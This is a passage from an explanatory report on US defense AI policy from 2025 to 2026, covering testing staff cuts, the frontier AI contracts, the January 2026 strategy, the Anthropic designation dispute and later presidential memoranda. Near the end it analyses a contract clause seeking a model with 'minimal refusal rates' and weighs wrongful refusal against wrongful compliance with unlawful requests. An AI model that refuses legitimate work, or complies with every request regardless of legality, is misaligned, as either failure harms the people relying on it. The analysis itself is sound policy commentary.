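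Counts of the earlier staff differ. Military Times (2025) got its count from a defense official. The other two figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. One is the sum of a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), and the other is from *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), a Breaking Defense article on that report.

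| Count | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defense official, in Military Times | 82 civilians and 12 military | 30 civilians and 15 military |
| Authorized civilian posts, in GAO's table | 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Civilian posts, in Breaking Defense | 126, of which 106 filled | 30 |

The total in the first row fell from 94 to 45, so "half" is about right. The civilian staff shrank by a larger share, at least 63% on any of these counts, before the office regained some posts.

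After the cut, the number of programs under the office's testing oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to GAO, though part of the drop came from programs being cancelled or merged. Staff told GAO that they now had more programs each, or programs outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

It is much less clear that the cut removed a check on the July prototypes. The office mainly oversees major weapons programs, and no known record shows that it had a role in vetting the four companies' models. Military Times (2026) reported that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs even in the "middle tier", which uses a faster route to the field. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of non-major programs. The four awards were small prototype agreements,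 so the office probably would not have overseen them even before the cut.

The cut could still matter later, if a frontier model became part of a major weapon. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the office's last two directors, argued more broadly in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that the department was losing experienced testers before it had reliable automated tools to replace them. Hegseth made the cut for the sake of speed, but they thought that less testing could slow adoption, since commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits nobody has explained to them.

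### What the contracts required

The public could not check the official's promise against the contracts until 2026, when The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of them through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the original July 2025 terms and later amendments.

Under the original terms, all four companies agreed to "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict dangers their technology might create. Their engineers and policy experts would also join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as a game. Google would lead several seminars on using AI responsibly. The companies would brief officials on how well their models performed, and the department could give the companies benchmark datasets (collections of test problems) for military uses.

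These terms partly support the official, because they show that the department had planned for risk when it signed the contracts. But most of this work differs from testing a prototype. The forecasting clause covers "subsequent near-term" models and features, so it was meant to prepare the department for what came next. A tabletop exercise can show that officers would trust an agent too much, but it won't measure how often the agent is wrong. Seminars teach people about the technology in general.

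The benchmarks come closest to what Shanahan wanted. If the department writes test problems from its own work, it can measure whether a model does that work well. But a high score means little if the company has trained its model on the problems, deliberately or by accident, so the department would need to withhold some of them. The published terms, as The Intercept describes them, do not show whether it did, or whether government staff ran their own tests.

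Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies had a conflict of interest when they reported the risks of their own products. She said their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and tended to emphasize risks that suited them, such as an AI arms race. She is right about the conflict, and the clause relies on the companies' judgment. But the companies also know things about their unreleased models that outsiders don't, and asking for that knowledge does not prevent the department from checking it. The visible terms do not require the independent assessment Khlaaf wanted, but they do not rule one out.

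The contracts also bear on her warning about experiments. They allowed the companies to receive sensitive information, including briefings on missions and threats, and provided for "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The Intercept does not report that anyone fine-tuned a model on secret data under these terms, but the work could evidently go well beyond harmless trials with made-up records.

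The government heavily redacted many of the documents. In later versions, it withheld the descriptions of tasks added after July 2025, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so the missing text could contain the tests that critics asked for. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that one 2026 version of OpenAI's agreement has a task called "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement". The Pentagon and OpenAI say that version was a draft, and the government blacked out everything under the same heading in the next version.

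## Reorganization, departure and the policy that followed, August 2025 to December 2026

On August 14, 2025, a month after CDAO announced the frontier AI contracts, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg placed the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Matty left in December. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed an AI strategy that put speed ahead of caution more openly than any of Matty's known statements had. Matty is not known to have helped write it.

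### The move under Emil Michael

Feinberg's memorandum gave Michael "authority, direction, and control" of CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*. The office kept its statutory duties, but Matty no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary, who usually runs the department day to day. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called the move "an effective demotion".

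Feinberg also asked Michael to recommend changes to CDAO's charter and a future home for its two big data platforms, Advana and the Maven Smart System. Matty's office had to supply the data and cost estimates. "All actions must accelerate, not impede, our ability to field AI capabilities," Feinberg wrote.

Critics feared the move would slow AI down. Shanahan, who had recently pressed CDAO about testing, said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025) that the move signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Horowitz, by then a former official, thought the department had already been too slow to spread AI. An unnamed defense official replied that the change would add no layers of review, and CDAO (2025) predicted that it would speed up the department's use of AI. Andrew Mapes, Matty's former deputy, later defended the change in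 Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying the office could work faster, partly because it no longer had to maintain its own business office. Matty has made no known statement about the move.

None of these people discussed safeguards, but the move affected one. Directive 3000.09 requires the holders of three positions, including Michael's, to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. CDAO advises on whether such a weapon is consistent with the ethical principles. Michael now supervised CDAO as well as being one of the three approvers. Michael did not control the other two approvals, but an AI chief with doubts about a weapon Michael favored would now have to raise them with Michael, the chief's own boss.

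### Michael's complaint and the staff who left

By August 2025, many senior leaders and technical employees had left CDAO. Vincent (2025), in *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale*, linked the departures to President Trump's cuts to the federal workforce. Michael, who was trying to recruit replacements, gave a different explanation in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort*. He said the office had once had great engineers and some excitement around it, but "because it wasn't moving to capability, a lot of the good talent left".

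Michael complained that CDAO had not turned enough of its work into tools that people could use. Khlaaf and Shanahan had worried instead that it was buying powerful models without showing that anyone had tested them. Both complaints could be correct, since an office can deliver few tools and still not test them enough. It is unclear how far Michael was criticizing Matty. DefenseScoop had asked about Matty's status, but Michael answered by talking about the office's history, which he admitted he knew mostly from outside because he had arrived only on May 20.

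Neither article says how many people left or names anyone who had worked on responsible AI, so the exodus does not show whether CDAO lost the people who maintained the Toolkit.

### GenAI.mil and Matty's exit

In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. It started with a government version of Google's Gemini. Michael had said shortly before that the department aimed to reach some or all of its three million users, and that they would learn how to use AI once they had access to it.

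A week after the launch, DefenseScoop reported that Matty was leaving to work on Golden Dome, a planned U.S. missile defense system. Matty had led CDAO for about eight months. DefenseScoop gave no reason for the move and did not quote Matty. Mapes became acting chief.

GenAI.mil grew quickly after that. Michael (2026) told Congress on May 14 that it had attracted over 1.4 million users, who had entered 65 million prompts in five months, or about 46 each. Stanley (2026), the new AI chief, wrote in *Written Statement for the Record* for the same hearing that the platform had over 1.2 million users and had delivered training to more than 30,000 people. That is about 2.5% of Stanley's user count. Some of the rest may have had other training, but 2.5% is a low figure to report to Congress when the "traceable" principle requires personnel to understand the technology they use.

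Michael also described a case very similar to the planning model discussed earlier. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise. Such an order normally takes a team of writers six to nine months, but nine writers using the AI finished in six weeks. Michael did not report how many errors the draft contained or how the staff had checked it. The exercise would have been a good opportunity to count errors, since they do little harm there.

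### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth signed the strategy, one of three technology memoranda described in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), on January 9, 2026. He told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He did not define alignment, which in AI research means how well a system's behavior matches what people intend.

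The claim is plausible for a tool that drafts letters, since a person can catch its mistakes and delay does real harm. It is much harder to defend for every use the strategy covers. Hegseth applied the same rule to such tools and to Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven lead projects, which would develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

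Hegseth told the department to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, authorizations to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring, along with other policies that inhibit rapid fielding. His wording on testing is ambiguous. He may have meant obstacles that slow testing, such as a shortage of test sites, or he may have meant that testing is itself one of the policies that inhibit rapid fielding. The grammar slightly favors the first reading, but the reference to "other policies" favors the second.

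Other instructions are clearer:

- Michael would set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- CDAO would arrange for the latest models to be available to troops within 30 days of their public release, and this would be a primary criterion for future purchases.
- CDAO would measure how fast the lead projects deployed AI, how much people used it and what effect it had on missions.

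The board matters because the ethical principles and Directive 3000.09 are department policy, not statute. Under the directive, only the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews of autonomous weapons. Hegseth did not say whether the board could now waive them too.

Even a willing tester would struggle to meet the 30-day target. If four suppliers each released a model every three months, a new one would arrive about every three weeks. Automated tests could keep up, but trials in which officers use the model in a realistic exercise probably could not. Hegseth set no minimum for such testing and did not ask CDAO to report error rates.

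Under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth wrote that the department must not use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and that it must use models free from company policies that could limit lawful military applications. CDAO had 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", the strategy's only new test of the models themselves. Officials had 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth also directed CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with the strategy. The public text does not mention the five principles, the Toolkit or Directive 3000.09, but the strategy also has a classified annex.

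### Hegseth's speech and Martell's reply

Hegseth presented the strategy at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas on January 12 and named Cameron Stanley, an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private sector, as the next AI chief. According to C. Todd Lopez's report for the department, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that barriers to data sharing, testing and contracting were "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", and that "we are blowing up these barriers". The speech has the same ambiguity as the strategy, but troops and program managers who heard it would reasonably conclude that they should report a slow test as a problem.

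Hegseth also announced the end of "equitable AI", which he associated with diversity programs and social justice. Responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws governing" the department. He rejected the name of one of the five principles but did not address most of its content. A developer who checks for unintended bias might find that a target recognition system was trained on very few images of snow. That system would be less accurate in winter, so developers still have a reason to check for bias if AI must be "objectively truthful".

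Martell, who preceded Matty's predecessor and is now the chief technology officer of Lockheed Martin, said at an aerospace conference that week that "industry has kind of punted the evaluation" of AI to its customers, Marjorie Censer reported in Aerospace America. He argued that nobody would deliver an F-35 fighter and leave the buyer to find out whether it flew, and that AI companies should verify their products too.

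He saw value in Hegseth's push for speed because he thought it would make industry help everyone learn when AI is useful. His proposal differs from Khlaaf's, since she distrusts companies' assessments of their own products, but the two are compatible if companies test first and the government then checks the results. Government tests would be necessary in any case, because a company cannot fully test a model on secret missions that it knows little about. Martell accepted part of this, saying that users need training in how to evaluate the tools.

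### Stanley's testimony

Stanley's written statement in May 2026 was mostly about speed in combat. Since February, CDAO's teams had supported Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Stanley said that Maven and the department's data platform had enabled forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere, Stanley said that the time needed to synchronize targeting had fallen from weeks to hours, which may refer to a different part of the process.

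Stanley gave no figures for mistaken identifications, rejected recommendations or civilian harm. Without them, Congress could not tell how much of the time saved came from reducing human checks. He did say that the Maven team built tools to "amplify human judgment", and that AI agents on GenAI.mil give guidance on the law of armed conflict. He also described Swarm Forge, one of the lead projects, as a "semi-autonomous" drone swarm program. If the drones meet the directive's definition of semi-autonomous and have no autonomous mode, they would not need the senior reviews.

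Stanley's statement does not mention the five principles, the Toolkit or Directive 3000.09. As with Martell's first testimony, this omission is weak evidence that he had abandoned them. The lack of test results matters more, because he was asking Congress to support the spread of these systems to more than three million users and cited their performance in war as proof that they work.

### The dispute with Anthropic

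The 2025 agreements paid for prototypes. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to expand them and run the models on its classified networks. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Anthropic insisted on two contractual restrictions to rule out certain uses of its models in mass surveillance of US citizens and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department refused, arguing that defense software must be available for "all lawful purposes".

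The second restriction was stricter than Pentagon policy, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. The department could reasonably object to a supplier asking for this. But the directive is policy, not law, and the department can change it, so a promise to stay within the law would not have guaranteed Anthropic that even the existing reviews would continue.

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, as The Intercept reported, and banned its services from government use. Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September 10.

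The courts have split over two designations, which rest on different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by 2 to 1. The majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

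### OpenAI's amendment and the refusal-rate documents

OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to work on classified networks. OpenAI reportedly finalized its deal on February 27, 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "definitely rushed". The Intercept obtained an amendment dated the same day, under which OpenAI's engineers would help government staff use the system and could go to combat commands. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet released their classified-network agreements.

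OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement bars the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that resemble those it refused to accept from Anthropic. The available text is too short to show how similar the two sets of limits are or who decides when OpenAI's apply.

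An earlier version of the OpenAI contract, numbered P00003, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely declines requests. The military has good reasons to want this, since an intelligence analyst cannot use a model that will not discuss missiles. However, a model can reach the lowest possible refusal rate by complying with every request, including unlawful ones. A sensible test would count wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance separately.

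It is disputed whether OpenAI ever agreed to the clause. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003 that day. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the final contract contained the clause. OpenAI says the department proposed the wording and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. That account is consistent with the February 6 signature if the final P00003 had different wording. The documents are good evidence that someone in the department wanted the clause, but weak evidence that it took effect.

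### The commitments in December 2026

No known order has withdrawn the five ethical principles. Hegseth rejected "equitable AI" in a speech, but that did not rescind the 2020 memorandum, and the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 still requires weapons that use AI to comply with all five. However, CDAO has been under orders since January to align its guidance with the strategy, and officials have since described responsible AI in other terms.

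The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, revived some of the earlier responsible AI ideas under new names. It required national security agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and to test it rigorously.

| Principle of 2020 | Hegseth's strategy and speech, January 2026 | Trump's memorandum, June 2026 |
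|---|---|---|
| Responsible | AI use must be lawful | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for civil liberties and privacy |
| Equitable | Rejected by name; no ideological "tuning" | No ideological bias |
| Traceable | No equivalent | Training in AI's capabilities and limits; no general duty to make systems auditable |
| Reliable | "Objectively truthful" and secure | Reliable and robust, with testing |
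| Governable | No equivalent | People can monitor a system and correct it |

Trump also told agencies to prevent companies from disabling or materially changing a model that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. This ban would also help keep test results from going out of date. Trump gave the department and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard testing methods, which may stay secret. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* connects the memorandum's rule on ending contracts with the Anthropic dispute.

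The Toolkit's status is less certain. No known announcement has withdrawn or replaced it, and no public figures show how many teams use it. Since it was always voluntary, the department could stop using it without saying so.

Directive 3000.09 was still the department's policy in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* described it. In the June memorandum, Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Annual review suits a policy on fast-moving technology, but it also gives the department a yearly chance to loosen the rules. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed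 human judgment.

There is no known public report that Hegseth issued the update by early December. If he did not, the 2023 version, with its testing rules and senior reviews, remains in force.

Congress has started to put parts of the directive into law, where the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. The fiscal 2026 defense act has a section on notification of waivers under the directive, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists as enacted. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of next year's act. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would codify the review process and specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Operators would need ways to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control,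 and the system would have to record how it selected targets.

The committee would also make the operational test office responsible for checking that these systems work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, on top of the 2025 staff cuts. Congress was still working on the bill on December 3, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).
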